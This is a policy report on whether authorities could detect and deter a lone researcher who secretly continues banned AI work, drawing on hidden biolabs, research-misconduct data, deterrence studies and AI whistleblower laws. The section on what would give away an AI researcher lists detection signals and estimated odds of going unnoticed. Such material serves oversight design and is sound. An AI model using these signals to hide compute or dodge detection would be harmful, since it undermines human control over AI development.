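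In April 2025, a cleaner entered the usually locked garage of a Las Vegas house. She saw fridges, beakers of reddish liquid and what she took to be a centrifuge, and noticed a smell like a dirty hospital. She told police that she and a handyman then fell badly ill (Pezenik, 2026, *Housecleaner said multiple illnesses tied to Las Vegas house*). Her tip reached the FBI's Las Vegas office through its Sacramento office on 9 January 2026, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Police and the FBI began searching the house on 31 January.

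Authorities might have found the Las Vegas laboratory much sooner. Zieba told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that her office had discovered ties between Reedley and Las Vegas in 2023. At a press conference described in the Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas* (2026), she said anyone could have made the connection by searching public records online. The police report alleges that Zhu and the property manager had more than 460 phone calls in a year while Zhu was in custody. Zhu's lawyer denied that his client was involved in any laboratory at the house.

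Most of the recovered material was consistent with parts for diagnostic test kits, the FBI said in a statement quoted in KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab*. Investigators also found old influenza samples, which genetic sequencing showed were not engineered, but no sign of a continuing threat to the public. The FBI did not explain why the material was there. Its laboratory had tested only 15 of the 1,266 samples it received, according to SNCTC, and Las Vegas police planned to have more tested. *Feds drop case against man arrested in Las Vegas biolab investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors later dropped a federal gun charge against the property manager.

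### The gap in the law

American oversight of biological research depends mostly on which agents a laboratory uses and who pays for the work. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates a list of especially dangerous agents and toxins, such as anthrax and ricin. Howell calls it the only federal biosafety law with enforceable penalties. Most other rules apply only to federally funded research, but about a quarter of American pathogen research happens in the private sector. A privately funded laboratory that avoids the listed agents can therefore operate with almost no federal biosafety oversight.

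Buying the material is also easy. Buyers of cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine, must show photo ID, but the House Select Committee on the CCP found no similar requirement for pathogens outside the list. Zhu's companies bought some of their pathogens from respected American laboratories, apparently without any vetting.

Private laboratories must obey other laws. For example, importing infectious agents requires a CDC permit, and the committee found evidence that Zhu's business had broken that rule. But officials entered the Reedley laboratory under building laws, and Zhu was prosecuted under medical device laws.

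Costa's bill, the Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act, would require distributors of highly pathogenic agents to keep electronic logbooks of who bought each agent and why, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 5747*. The bill would also have officials regularly evaluate high-containment laboratories and would set up a federal team to respond to suspicious ones.

The first version of the bill stalled in a House committee in 2024, according to the Mid Valley Times' *Reedley biolab operator found guilty on 12 counts of fraud* (2026). Costa reintroduced it in October 2025, and in February 2026 six representatives from both parties asked for a hearing (Costa, Kiley and colleagues, *Letter Calling for an Hearing on H.R.5747*). The bill now has a Senate companion, but LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB5747* records no House action after its referral to committee.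 The STOP Health Threats Act, which would train local responders, was also still in committee in February. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027. The city and county of Fresno have adopted their own rules for private laboratories.

A logbook might not have exposed Zhu, who lied to the FDA about his name and could have lied to a supplier about why he wanted the pathogens. Purchase records are most useful when investigators already have a suspect or when someone regularly checks them for unusual buyers.

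### Herpes vaccinations in hotel rooms

William Halford resembled the lone researcher more closely than Zhu did. Halford was a microbiologist, not a physician, at Southern Illinois University's medical school, and he had created a weakened live herpes virus that he believed could work as a vaccine. In 2013 he injected at least eight people with it in hotel rooms near the laboratory, without approval from an ethics board or the FDA.

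In 2015 Halford co-founded Rational Vaccines, which tested the vaccine on the Caribbean island of St Kitts the following year. The 20 participants had herpes, and most were Americans who flew there for the injections. Again, neither an ethics board nor the FDA oversaw the trial.

The company did not hide the St Kitts trial, and the university publicly promoted Halford's research. In August 2017, Marisa Taylor, a reporter at Kaiser Health News, revealed that the trial had lacked the usual safety oversight. Halford had died of cancer two months earlier. The hotel injections became public only in November 2017, when Kaiser Health News reported them, using participants' emails and an interview with one of them. These patients had known about the injections for four years, but they wanted a treatment, and speaking publicly could have meant revealing their infection.

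The university at first said that the company was responsible for the St Kitts trial. After an internal inquiry, it told the US Department of Health and Human Services that Halford had seriously violated research rules and university policy. The government of St Kitts and Nevis said that nobody had asked for its approval, and opened its own investigation. In April 2018 Kaiser Health News reported that the FDA had begun a criminal investigation and was examining, among other things, whether anyone had helped Halford. These responses came too late to stop either of Halford's experiments or to punish him.

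### Who noticed, and how late

| Hidden work | What gave it away | Who noticed | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresno warehouse | A dispute over faulty tests | A customer with a court order | Up to four years after the company moved in |
| Reedley warehouse | A hose through a wall | A building code officer | Probably a few months after the move |
| Las Vegas garage | Fridges and a foul smell | A cleaner | About two years after the material arrived |
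| Halford's St Kitts trial | The company's own publicity | A journalist | About a year after the trial |
| Halford's hotel injections | Participants' emails | A journalist | Four years after the injections |

The people who made these discoveries were there, or asking questions, for some other reason and noticed traces of the work. None of the discoveries came from an agency searching for secret laboratories. He Jiankui's project became public in a similar way, when a journalist found its entry in a trial registry.

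Nobody knows how many laboratories have escaped notice, so these delays may be shorter than average. Zhu's business was also more conspicuous than a person running experiments at home, because it had employees, customers, mice and a million test kits to ship.

### What would give away an AI researcher

Electricity use could expose a researcher running AI chips at home. Sixteen H100 chips running constantly would draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly 16 times the average American home's use, which would stand out on the power company's meter. But two chips would only about triple the household's consumption, which could look like an electric car and a heated pool.

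Zhu's freezers needed more power than the building's wiring could supply. Sixteen chips would draw about 83 amps at 240 volts, less than half the 200-amp supply that many American houses have. The researcher might need an electrician to add circuits, but would not necessarily have to break the law. The chips would also give off as much heat as 13 portable heaters, and a neighbour might hear the cooling equipment.

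Police have used heat and electricity use to investigate people suspected of growing cannabis indoors. In *Kyllo v. United States*, federal agents examined a suspect's electricity bills and pointed a thermal camera at his house. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that using the camera was a search, which generally requires a warrant. A government that wanted to scan whole neighbourhoods for hot garages would therefore face a serious constitutional obstacle. It might get electricity records more easily, but in using them it would also find cryptocurrency miners and legal cannabis growers.

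Chip purchases would reveal less, especially if the researcher bought the chips before the shutdown, when nobody had a reason to question the sale. Chip tracking could help only with later buyers.

Besides the provider, a spouse, an accountant or a tax inspector might question a researcher's cloud bills, since renting 16 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $280,000. But payments alone did not expose Zhu. His business received more than $1.3 million in unexplained transfers from Chinese banks over a few years, and the congressional committee established this only after the warehouse had become a scandal.

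Publication is the most promising of these signs because it can reveal what the researcher has done as well as what equipment they own. Halford's company wanted investors and patients, so it publicised a trial that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If an AI researcher posts a surprisingly efficient training method, experts may ask how they developed it, but a researcher who publishes nothing would avoid such questions.

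An official who followed one of these signs would still have to recognise what they found. Harper could read "HIV" on a vial, but computers in a researcher's spare room would look the same from the doorway whether they were training a banned model or rendering a film. Investigators would need to examine the files, and a hot room or a high electricity bill might not justify a warrant.

Officials who can't judge what they are looking at may also overreact. In February 2026 a landlord in Irvine, California, reported suspicious activity at a rented property, where police found a home chemistry laboratory. The response grew to include the FBI and the National Guard and lasted several days, according to Think Global Health, but the laboratory belonged to a 17-year-old college student doing cancer research. Think Global Health recommends that every state have a team of biological experts whom local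 officials can call. After an AI shutdown, a code officer who thought to call a similar team of engineers could get help telling a gaming hobby from a banned experiment.

Accidental discovery also takes time, and some AI research is very quick. Suppose an outsider has a 25% chance each year of stumbling on a cluster of 16 H100s. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take that cluster two years and have a 56% chance of finishing undetected. But about half of the recent training methods Barnett studied took no more computation than the same cluster could do in a day. Even if the researcher needed a week of experiments, an outsider would have about a 0.6% chance of finding the cluster in that week.

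## Whether punishment stops researchers who break the rules

If outsiders rarely find hidden work in time, a government has to rely more on the threat of punishment to keep people from starting it. The longest record of how scientists respond to such a threat comes from research misconduct, which US federal rules define as fabrication (inventing data), falsification (manipulating or omitting data so that the record is inaccurate) and plagiarism.

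### How often scientists cheat, and who reports it

*How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) was the first attempt to combine surveys of research misconduct. Fanelli reviewed 21 surveys and pooled 18, leaving out plagiarism because it doesn't distort scientific knowledge. In the seven surveys that asked scientists about their own conduct, about 2% admitted fabricating, falsifying or altering data at least once (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 4.5%). In the 12 that asked about colleagues, 14% knew of someone who had (10% to 20%).

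The figure for fraud by colleagues may be too high, since several people can describe the same incident. Fanelli thinks the figure for scientists' own fraud is too low, because they have good reason to hide it even in an anonymous survey. Among biomedical trainees at the University of California, San Diego, 4.9% said they had modified results, but 81% said they would select, omit or fabricate data to win a grant or publish a paper.

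*Repairing research integrity* (Titus, Wells and Rhoades, 2008) surveyed researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health about misconduct they had seen in their own departments over three years. It asked only one scientist in each department, which reduced double counting. According to *Survey* (Fisher, 2008), 2,212 scientists at 605 institutions replied, and nearly 9% had seen possible misconduct. Respondents described 201 likely incidents, or three a year for every 100 researchers, according to an extract in *An alarming picture of scientific misconduct in the USA* (Coturnix, 2008).

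Someone had reported 58% of the incidents to the institution, and 37% went unreported. According to Fanelli, the scientists surveyed had made the report themselves in only 24% of cases. Some of the others knew that a colleague had already reported the incident, so not all of them were necessarily unwilling to report.

A newer Dutch survey of 6,813 researchers, *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, produced higher figures. About 4.3% had fabricated data in the previous three years and 4.2% had falsified it. The survey used randomised response, a method in which chance decides whether a person answers truthfully or gives a set answer. Suppose a coin toss makes half of the respondents tick "yes" whatever they have done. If 52% tick "yes", about 4% of those who answered truthfully admitted misconduct, but nobody can tell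 who they were. This protection may explain the higher figures.

### From an allegation to a finding

Cases usually start with a complaint from a colleague, or from a reader who notices something wrong in a published paper, such as a duplicated image. Inspections are less common but can also uncover misconduct. Fanelli notes that the US Food and Drug Administration's routine audits between 1977 and 1990 led it to judge 2% of clinical investigators guilty of serious misconduct.

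The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. The revised rule, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), applies to allegations that institutions receive from 1 January 2026. The accused researcher's institution first checks that the allegation is credible and falls under the rule, then holds an inquiry, for which it now has 90 days instead of 60. If the evidence warrants it, the institution conducts a full investigation. ORI then reviews the result and decides whether to make a finding of its own.

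A finding of misconduct requires proof that it more likely than not occurred, that it departed significantly from accepted practice, and that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The rule generally covers only the past six years, with exceptions for researchers who have reused the false work in that time and for misconduct that may endanger the public.

The rule covers only research that the Public Health Service supports or has been asked to support. It does not apply to a scientist who uses only private money and never applies for a grant. Most federal biosafety rules likewise do not apply to privately funded laboratories.

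The table shows the outcomes of recent cases. The figures come from the Office of Research Integrity's *Annual Report CY 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and from Martin and Merrill's (2026) breakdown of the 2024 report.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allegations received | 713 | 446 |
| Cases opened | 117 | 147 |
| Closed before a full investigation | 39 | 50 |
| Closed after an investigation found no misconduct | 31 | 43 |
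| Institution found misconduct, but ORI made no finding | 43 | 82 |
| ORI found misconduct | 6 | 2 |

The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) typically makes about ten misconduct findings a year but made two in 2025, the fewest since at least 2006, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025). More researchers face consequences than ORI's findings show, because when ORI declines to pursue a case, the institution's verdict stands, and the institution can still discipline or dismiss the researcher.

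These numbers allow a rough estimate of the chance of getting caught. According to *US research fraud poll sparks alarm* (Gill, 2008), Titus and colleagues' survey implies about 2,325 possible cases a year, of which 1,350 are reported. Ten ORI findings a year would be one for about every 230 incidents that a colleague noticed. Adding the cases in which only the institution found misconduct raises the share to about 2% in 2024 and 4% in 2025. The survey is two decades older than the case counts. Some of the incidents were probably innocent, but the estimate also leaves out misconduct that nobody noticed.

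### What sanctioned researchers did next

Governments have punished research misconduct for decades without much study of whether the punishment works. The National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) describes American policy as largely untested. The existing research mostly follows people's careers after a finding of misconduct.

Barbara Redman and Jon Merz studied 43 scientists whom the U.S. Office of Research Integrity had found guilty of misconduct between 1994 and 2001. According to Wayne State University's *Scientific Misconduct* (2008), the government barred all of them from its health advisory boards, excluded two-thirds from grants and contracts, and placed about half under supervision.

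Redman and Merz found publication records for 37 of the 43 researchers. Of these, 19 still published at least one paper a year and 12 had stopped publishing, as Katsnelson reports in *Does fraud mean career death?* The group's average fell from 2.1 papers a year to 1.0. Redman and Merz also traced the jobs of 28 people, 23 of whom had worked at universities. Ten of the 23 were still in academia, and eight had moved to industry.

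For *Life After Research Misconduct*, Galbraith searched in 2017 for later research activity by 284 researchers whom the US Office of Research Integrity had sanctioned, and found signs of it, such as publications or federal grants, for 134 (47%). Together they had received more than $123 million in federal support since their misconduct.

These studies don't measure how many people cheated again. Galbraith's 134 would include someone who returned to the laboratory and worked honestly for 20 years, which most people would call a success. The studies show that the penalties often leave a person able to do research. Ball (2008) reports that Merz acknowledged this could weaken the deterrent, which depends partly on scientists expecting banishment.

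Even so, everyone Redman and Merz interviewed described financial and personal hardship from the punishment, and some had become physically ill. Only seven people agreed to speak, and Redman thought they were probably the ones who had coped best. McCook's *Life After Fraud* describes how a three-year penalty can still be the first thing an employer finds online 20 years later.

### Three scientists who found another host

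Career statistics are little help in understanding what a determined person does when an institution says no. Three well-known cases are more useful, but they are well known because something went badly wrong, so they are not typical.

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by putting working genes into patients' bone marrow cells. He applied to the university's ethics committee in 1979. In July 1980, without its approval, he treated one patient in Jerusalem and another in Naples, and neither benefited. The committee rejected his proposal that same month. The Israeli hospital had agreed to a version of the experiment without recombinant DNA, but Cline used recombinant DNA anyway.

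The university had power over Cline's post and his experiments in California, but not over hospitals abroad. After newspapers revealed the treatments, he resigned as head of his division and lost some of his federal grants, but kept his professorship. These penalties were serious enough to warn other scientists, and he is not known to have tried the treatment again. But they came after both operations, so they could only affect what he and others did next.

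Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University announced in 2004 and 2005 that he had obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. A former member of his laboratory contacted a television programme, and in January 2006 a university panel concluded that he had fabricated the results. The university dismissed him, and the government withdrew his licence to do research on human embryos. A court later gave him a suspended prison sentence for embezzlement and for breaking the law on obtaining human eggs.

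However, the panel confirmed that Hwang's team really had cloned a dog. Within months of his dismissal, supporters had paid for a private institute near Seoul, the Sooam Biotech Research Foundation, where he cloned pets for paying customers. He later worked at a centre in Abu Dhabi that cloned camels. Withholding a licence was more effective. In 2008 the government refused his institute permission to resume research on human embryos, which he could not easily do in South Korea without official approval.

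The surgeon Paolo Macchiarini implanted plastic windpipes coated with patients' own stem cells. He operated on three people at Stockholm's Karolinska University Hospital in 2011 and 2012, and all three later died. The hospital ended the operations and did not renew his contract in 2013, but he kept his research post at the neighboring university, the Karolinska Institute. He also operated on patients in Krasnodar, Russia. Four Stockholm doctors filed complaints in 2014. The institute cleared him of misconduct in 2015 and did not dismiss him until March 2016, after a television documentary about the operations.

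When the Karolinska Institute dismissed the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini, he lost his laboratory and the institute's prestige. But the dismissal did not apply in Russia, where Kazan Federal University gave him a place to do animal research until it ended the project in 2017. In 2023 a Swedish appeal court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for gross assault on three patients he had operated on in Stockholm, more than a decade after the last of those operations.

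All three men needed facilities that somebody else controlled. A surgeon can't operate without a hospital, and Hwang needed eggs, animals and a staff. When a host institution refused, that part of the work stopped until another agreed. A researcher who can work on a few rented chips depends less on a host, and can switch cloud providers much faster than a surgeon can find a new hospital.

### Certainty and severity

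Economists and criminologists often describe the threat of punishment as a price. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the severity of the punishment. Suppose a researcher faces a 5% chance of a four-year prison sentence:

0.05 × 4 years = 0.2 years

Suppose a researcher who continues after a shutdown has a 5% chance of being caught and receiving a four-year sentence. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 4, or 0.2 years. A government could double that to 0.4 years by doubling either the chance of catching the researcher (0.10 × 4) or the sentence (0.05 × 8). Durlauf and Nagin make a comparison of this kind, holding the expected sentence constant to separate the effects of the certainty and severity of punishment.

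In practice, the chance of getting caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment. Nagin (2013), *Deterrence*, a research review by the Carnegie Mellon University criminologist Daniel Nagin, found that lengthening prison sentences that are already long deters modestly at most. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by the US Justice Department's research agency, the NIJ, calls the chance of getting caught "vastly more" powerful than the punishment.

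A later chapter by Nagin, also called *Deterrence*, describes the main evidence. Punishment usually becomes much harsher when a young offender reaches adulthood, but a careful study of criminal records in Florida found no clear drop in offending at 18. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on homicide. California's "three strikes" law had some effect. People with two serious convictions, who faced at least 25 years for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with only one serious conviction. By contrast, an experiment with people who had unpaid fines found that the threat of even a short jail stay was powerful when it was imminent and nearly certain.

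Increasing the number of police also reduces crime. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, doubling patrols in the places with the most crime cut calls about crime by 6% to 13%. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, published a review that reanalysed the data from several studies of imprisonment. Its author concluded that, at current levels, the prospect of prison mostly does "not much" to deter crime.

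One of Nagin's explanations is that a person loses a lot just by getting caught, such as a job, friends and a good name. Suppose the researcher in the example dreads these losses as much as six years in prison. The original expected penalty is then 0.05 × (4 + 6), or the equivalent of 0.5 years in prison. Doubling the sentence raises it to 0.05 × (8 + 6), or 0.7 years, while doubling the chance of capture raises it to 0.10 × (4 + 6), or 1.0 year.

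Some evidence suggests that the certainty of being caught matters to scientists too. In the Dutch survey, researchers who thought reviewers were likely to detect misconduct had lower odds of committing it (odds ratio 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88). This is only an association, and honest people may simply have more faith in reviewers.

The speed of punishment may also matter. Tyler (2024) ranks it behind certainty but ahead of severity, though Nagin points out that researchers have studied it much less. Scientific institutions are often slow to punish misconduct. In November 2026, China's National Health Commission announced penalties in 12 cases involving paper mills, companies that sell fake research. The penalties included ten-year bans from publicly funded projects, one of them over a paper published in 2017.

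Harsh penalties can make detection less likely. For example, a four-year sentence with a 5% chance of capture gives an expected penalty of 0.2 years. If doubling the sentence made colleagues half as willing to report, and the chance of capture fell to 2.5%, the expected penalty would still be 0.2 years, and the government would know about fewer offenders. Scientific American's *Faith in rehabilitation but not in official channels* suggests that scientists deal with young offenders privately because they fear that a formal report would end a career, although funding bans from the US Office of Research Integrity usually last three to ten years. Stemwedel (2014), in *Life after Misconduct*, argues that the prospect of rehabilitation could improve reporting.

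### When neither works

The calculation assumes that the researcher considers the punishment worth avoiding. Someone who believes the work will save thousands of lives may accept four or even 14 years in prison for it. Someone who expects to be proved right may not expect to serve the sentence. If that person is 90% sure that success will bring a pardon, their expected time in prison under a four-year sentence is less than five months, even if capture is certain.

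A higher chance of being discovered afterwards does little to deter people who plan to reveal the work themselves, as He Jiankui and Halford's company did.

Most people in the misconduct record think differently from an engineer who understands a shutdown order but believes it is a mistake. Retraction Watch's *How can institutions prevent scientific misconduct?* (2012) describes a group of sanctioned researchers, none of whom claimed that the offence should not count as misconduct. They tended to blame circumstances. One technician, for example, recorded false times for blood samples because he had too many to collect. Redman's interviewees gave more mixed accounts, and some said they hadn't known that what they did was wrong. A lighter workload might have prevented the technician's offence, but it wouldn't stop an engineer who disagrees with the order.

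Imprisoning a researcher interrupts the work, because a prisoner without a computer can't train models. The delay may help a lot if society uses it to prepare. But Nagin finds little evidence that imprisonment makes people less likely to reoffend, and some evidence that it makes them more likely to. That research covers ordinary criminals, but He Jiankui also returned to embryo research after prison, and Zhu committed fraud in California despite a Canadian judgment against him.

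### How much of this applies to AI

Most research misconduct is fabrication by people inside institutions, so a rate of 2% or 4% for inventing data is a poor guide to how likely an engineer is to continue banned AI work in secret. The temptations are different, and inventing a few numbers takes less commitment than running a private research project for months.

The reporting rate applies better to private AI work, as an upper bound. The scientists in the 2008 survey worked in the same department as the person they suspected, and their institutions had complaint procedures. Even so, more than a third of the incidents they saw went unreported. A friend who hears about private AI work over dinner would have weaker evidence and might not know whom to tell.

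The usual professional sanctions, such as losing a grant or a university post, would do little to deter an engineer who has neither and whose frontier career the shutdown has already ended. Having less to lose also changes which penalties deter best. If an engineer faces a 5% chance of capture and a four-year sentence, and the other losses from getting caught feel like six more years in prison, the expected penalty is 0.5 years. Doubling the sentence raises it to 0.7 years, and doubling the chance of capture raises it to 1. If those other losses feel like only one year, the expected penalty starts at 0.25 years, and the same changes raise it to 0.45 and 0.5. In this example, raising the chance of capture loses most of its advantage over lengthening the sentence.

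The strongest evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime comes from crimes that visible police can prevent. When German forces arrested the entire Danish police in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, but Nagin notes that crimes like fraud were less affected. Secret AI research is more like fraud, since a patrol car outside the house wouldn't discourage it. Nagin also doubts that better investigations after a crime raise the risk of capture much. More police would therefore do little to convince an engineer working at home that somebody will notice, unless people who know about the work are willing to report it.

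## Who would report a lone AI researcher

Suppose n people know about a secret project and each would report it with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 10%, the chance of a report is 19% with two confidants and 96% with 30. So someone will very likely report a researcher who needs a large team, but probably not one who tells only a spouse and an old colleague.

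Real confidants do not decide independently, because they often know each other and come to share a view of the project. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole circle thinks the work is harmless and nobody reports it, and a 50% chance that they are worried and each reports it with probability 20%. Each person's average chance of reporting is still 10%, but the chance that at least one of 30 people reports drops from 96% to 50%. For two people, it only drops from 19% to 18%.

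Each person in a large circle may also assume that someone else will report the researcher. If that lowered each person's chance of reporting to 1%, there would be only a 26% chance that any of 30 confidants would make a report. The researcher is also likely to confide in people who will keep quiet. About 60 outsiders knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing, and none is known to have alerted an authority.

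A lone AI researcher might have only two confidants, and each would have to be 50% likely to report the researcher for there to be a 75% chance that at least one does. Governments could try to make confidants more likely to report by protecting those who do, giving them somewhere to take their report, or paying them.

### What the whistleblower laws protect

A whistleblower is a person with inside knowledge who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act. Whistleblower laws mainly stop employers from punishing such people.

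| Law or proposal | What people can report | Whom it protects | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Violations of law; dangers from a "catastrophic risk" | Employees, but only some of them for dangers that break no law | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Breaches of the AI Act | People who learn of a breach through their work, and some of their relatives and colleagues | Protections in force since August 2026 |
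| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Violations of federal law; security lapses; poor responses to a "substantial and specific danger" | Current and former employees and contractors | Not passed |
| Defence-bill amendment | Nearly the same | Employees and contractors | Offered in June 2026, not law |
| Great American AI Act | Violations of federal AI law | Employees and contractors | Discussion draft |

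SB 53 lets any employee report a violation of the law. Only a "covered employee", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a danger that breaks no law, and the risk must be catastrophic. California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

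LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, notes that this definition excludes attacks directed by a person, however large. So SB 53 might not protect a covered employee who reported that somebody was preparing an open-weight model for hacking. The threshold also requires employees to estimate casualties before deciding whether it is safe to speak. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a danger of significant harm to even one person.

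California's protections are also cheap to violate. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a company a "large frontier developer", though the employee can also sue for damages. The protections don't cover contractors, because legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

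The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports and lets the office reply without learning who sent them. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, shareholders and trainees as well as employees, and extends to relatives who could face retaliation at work because of a report. LawAI notes that SB 53 has no such protection for families, although spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

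Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. A year later, Bill Sponsor's tracking page for the bill, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), still showed no action after its introduction.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. By mid-October the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In November, Congress was expected to finish the bill before the new Congress begins in January (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026). It had not become law by early December. Offering an amendment does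 not add it to the bill, so the final bill could still omit the whistleblower protections.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would protect workers who report violations of federal AI law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. It would also override for three years state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. If that included SB 53's whistleblower rules, some California employees would lose their right to report a danger that breaks no law, and would get nothing equivalent.

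In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on the draft. The announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), lists audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements but does not mention whistleblowers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. Committees approved 11 other AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to the headline of Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

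### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Laws that protect reports of illegal conduct did not help them, because the risks they feared were not illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives a more recent example. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government, it is unclear whether the law would have protected them.

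Grassley's bill would fill this gap with a standard that has applied to US government employees for decades. A federal employee can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety without showing that anyone broke a law. In a case about a police chief who had warned of understaffing, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe.

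The bill only protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to such a danger, though. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete those words, because an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. An employer could point to almost any response as a defence.

Whether a lone researcher's work is illegal depends on who ordered the shutdown. If Congress had banned the research, a former colleague could report a violation of federal law. But if a company had cancelled a project and the engineer had resigned and continued at home, the work might break a contract without breaking any AI law. The colleague's report would then have to meet the danger standard, which might be difficult. The colleague could point to a specific danger if the engineer had trained a model to attack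 hospital networks, but probably not if the engineer were testing cheaper training methods, because the harm would depend on what other people later did with those methods.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Even AI safety researchers can lose their jobs over what they tell an outside group. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI told reporters that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data* (2026).

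In an open letter a week later, the three denied mishandling sensitive information and said their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said "talking to METR" was part of the job. According to the letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies to keep AI models monitorable, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

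OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and followed an investigation that found violations of clear policies. The company gave no further details, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished a careless disclosure or a useful one.

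The legal protections might not have helped in either case. SB 53 and Grassley's bill protect reports to government authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not reports to METR. METR's staff would have a similar problem if they reported something they saw at OpenAI. Gitau and colleagues point out that outside evaluators often work with a developer through an unpaid partnership, so the developer is not their employer under the bill.

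An engineer who hears about a former colleague's project may want a second opinion before calling the authorities, and an outside evaluator would be a sensible person to ask. But explaining why the method is dangerous could mean describing confidential work from the company where both engineers learned it, and the dismissals give engineers a reason to be wary of doing that.

### Reporting a private individual

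Whistleblower laws are written for people who work for the organisation causing the danger, but a lone researcher usually employs nobody. SB 53's rules apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, far more than a few chips at home could perform.

Grassley's bill would reach somewhat further. It defines an employer as any person, including an individual, who pays someone for work in the course of commerce, so a freelance programmer paid by the researcher to prepare data might be protected. That protection may matter little, since the programmer's main worry probably wouldn't be getting fired. The bill also does not specify that the violation must be the employer's own. An engineer at an AI company who reported a former colleague to the government could therefore be protected if the company retaliated, perhaps because the report revealed that the company's training secrets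 had leaked.

These provisions do not help a friend or landlord, and neither does the EU directive, which covers information that people acquire through work. The AI Act also generally exempts research on a model that is not yet on the market, so a private experiment might not breach it.

An older federal law, section 1513(e) of the US criminal code, does protect friends and landlords. Under it, retaliating against anyone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. It would apply only if continuing the research were itself a federal crime or involved one. Federal trade-secret law also gives a former colleague some protection, because it allows people to disclose secrets in confidence to officials when reporting a suspected violation of law. Neither law protects someone who reports research that is dangerous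 but legal.

Most people who didn't report a lone researcher would probably be held back by something other than fear of retaliation. A friend could lose the friendship, a spouse may depend on the researcher's income, and a landlord may not realize that the machines in the spare room matter. Even scientists who have formal complaint procedures leave many incidents unreported.

Someone who suspected a lone researcher would have trouble finding the right office to tell. California's attorney general receives whistleblower reports about catastrophic risks but has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law. The state's emergency office receives companies' incident reports but has no clear power to make the companies change anything. According to LawAI, no federal authority has established that such risks fall under its jurisdiction. A landlord would most likely call the local police,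 who might not recognize that a hot room full of computers was being used for dangerous AI work.

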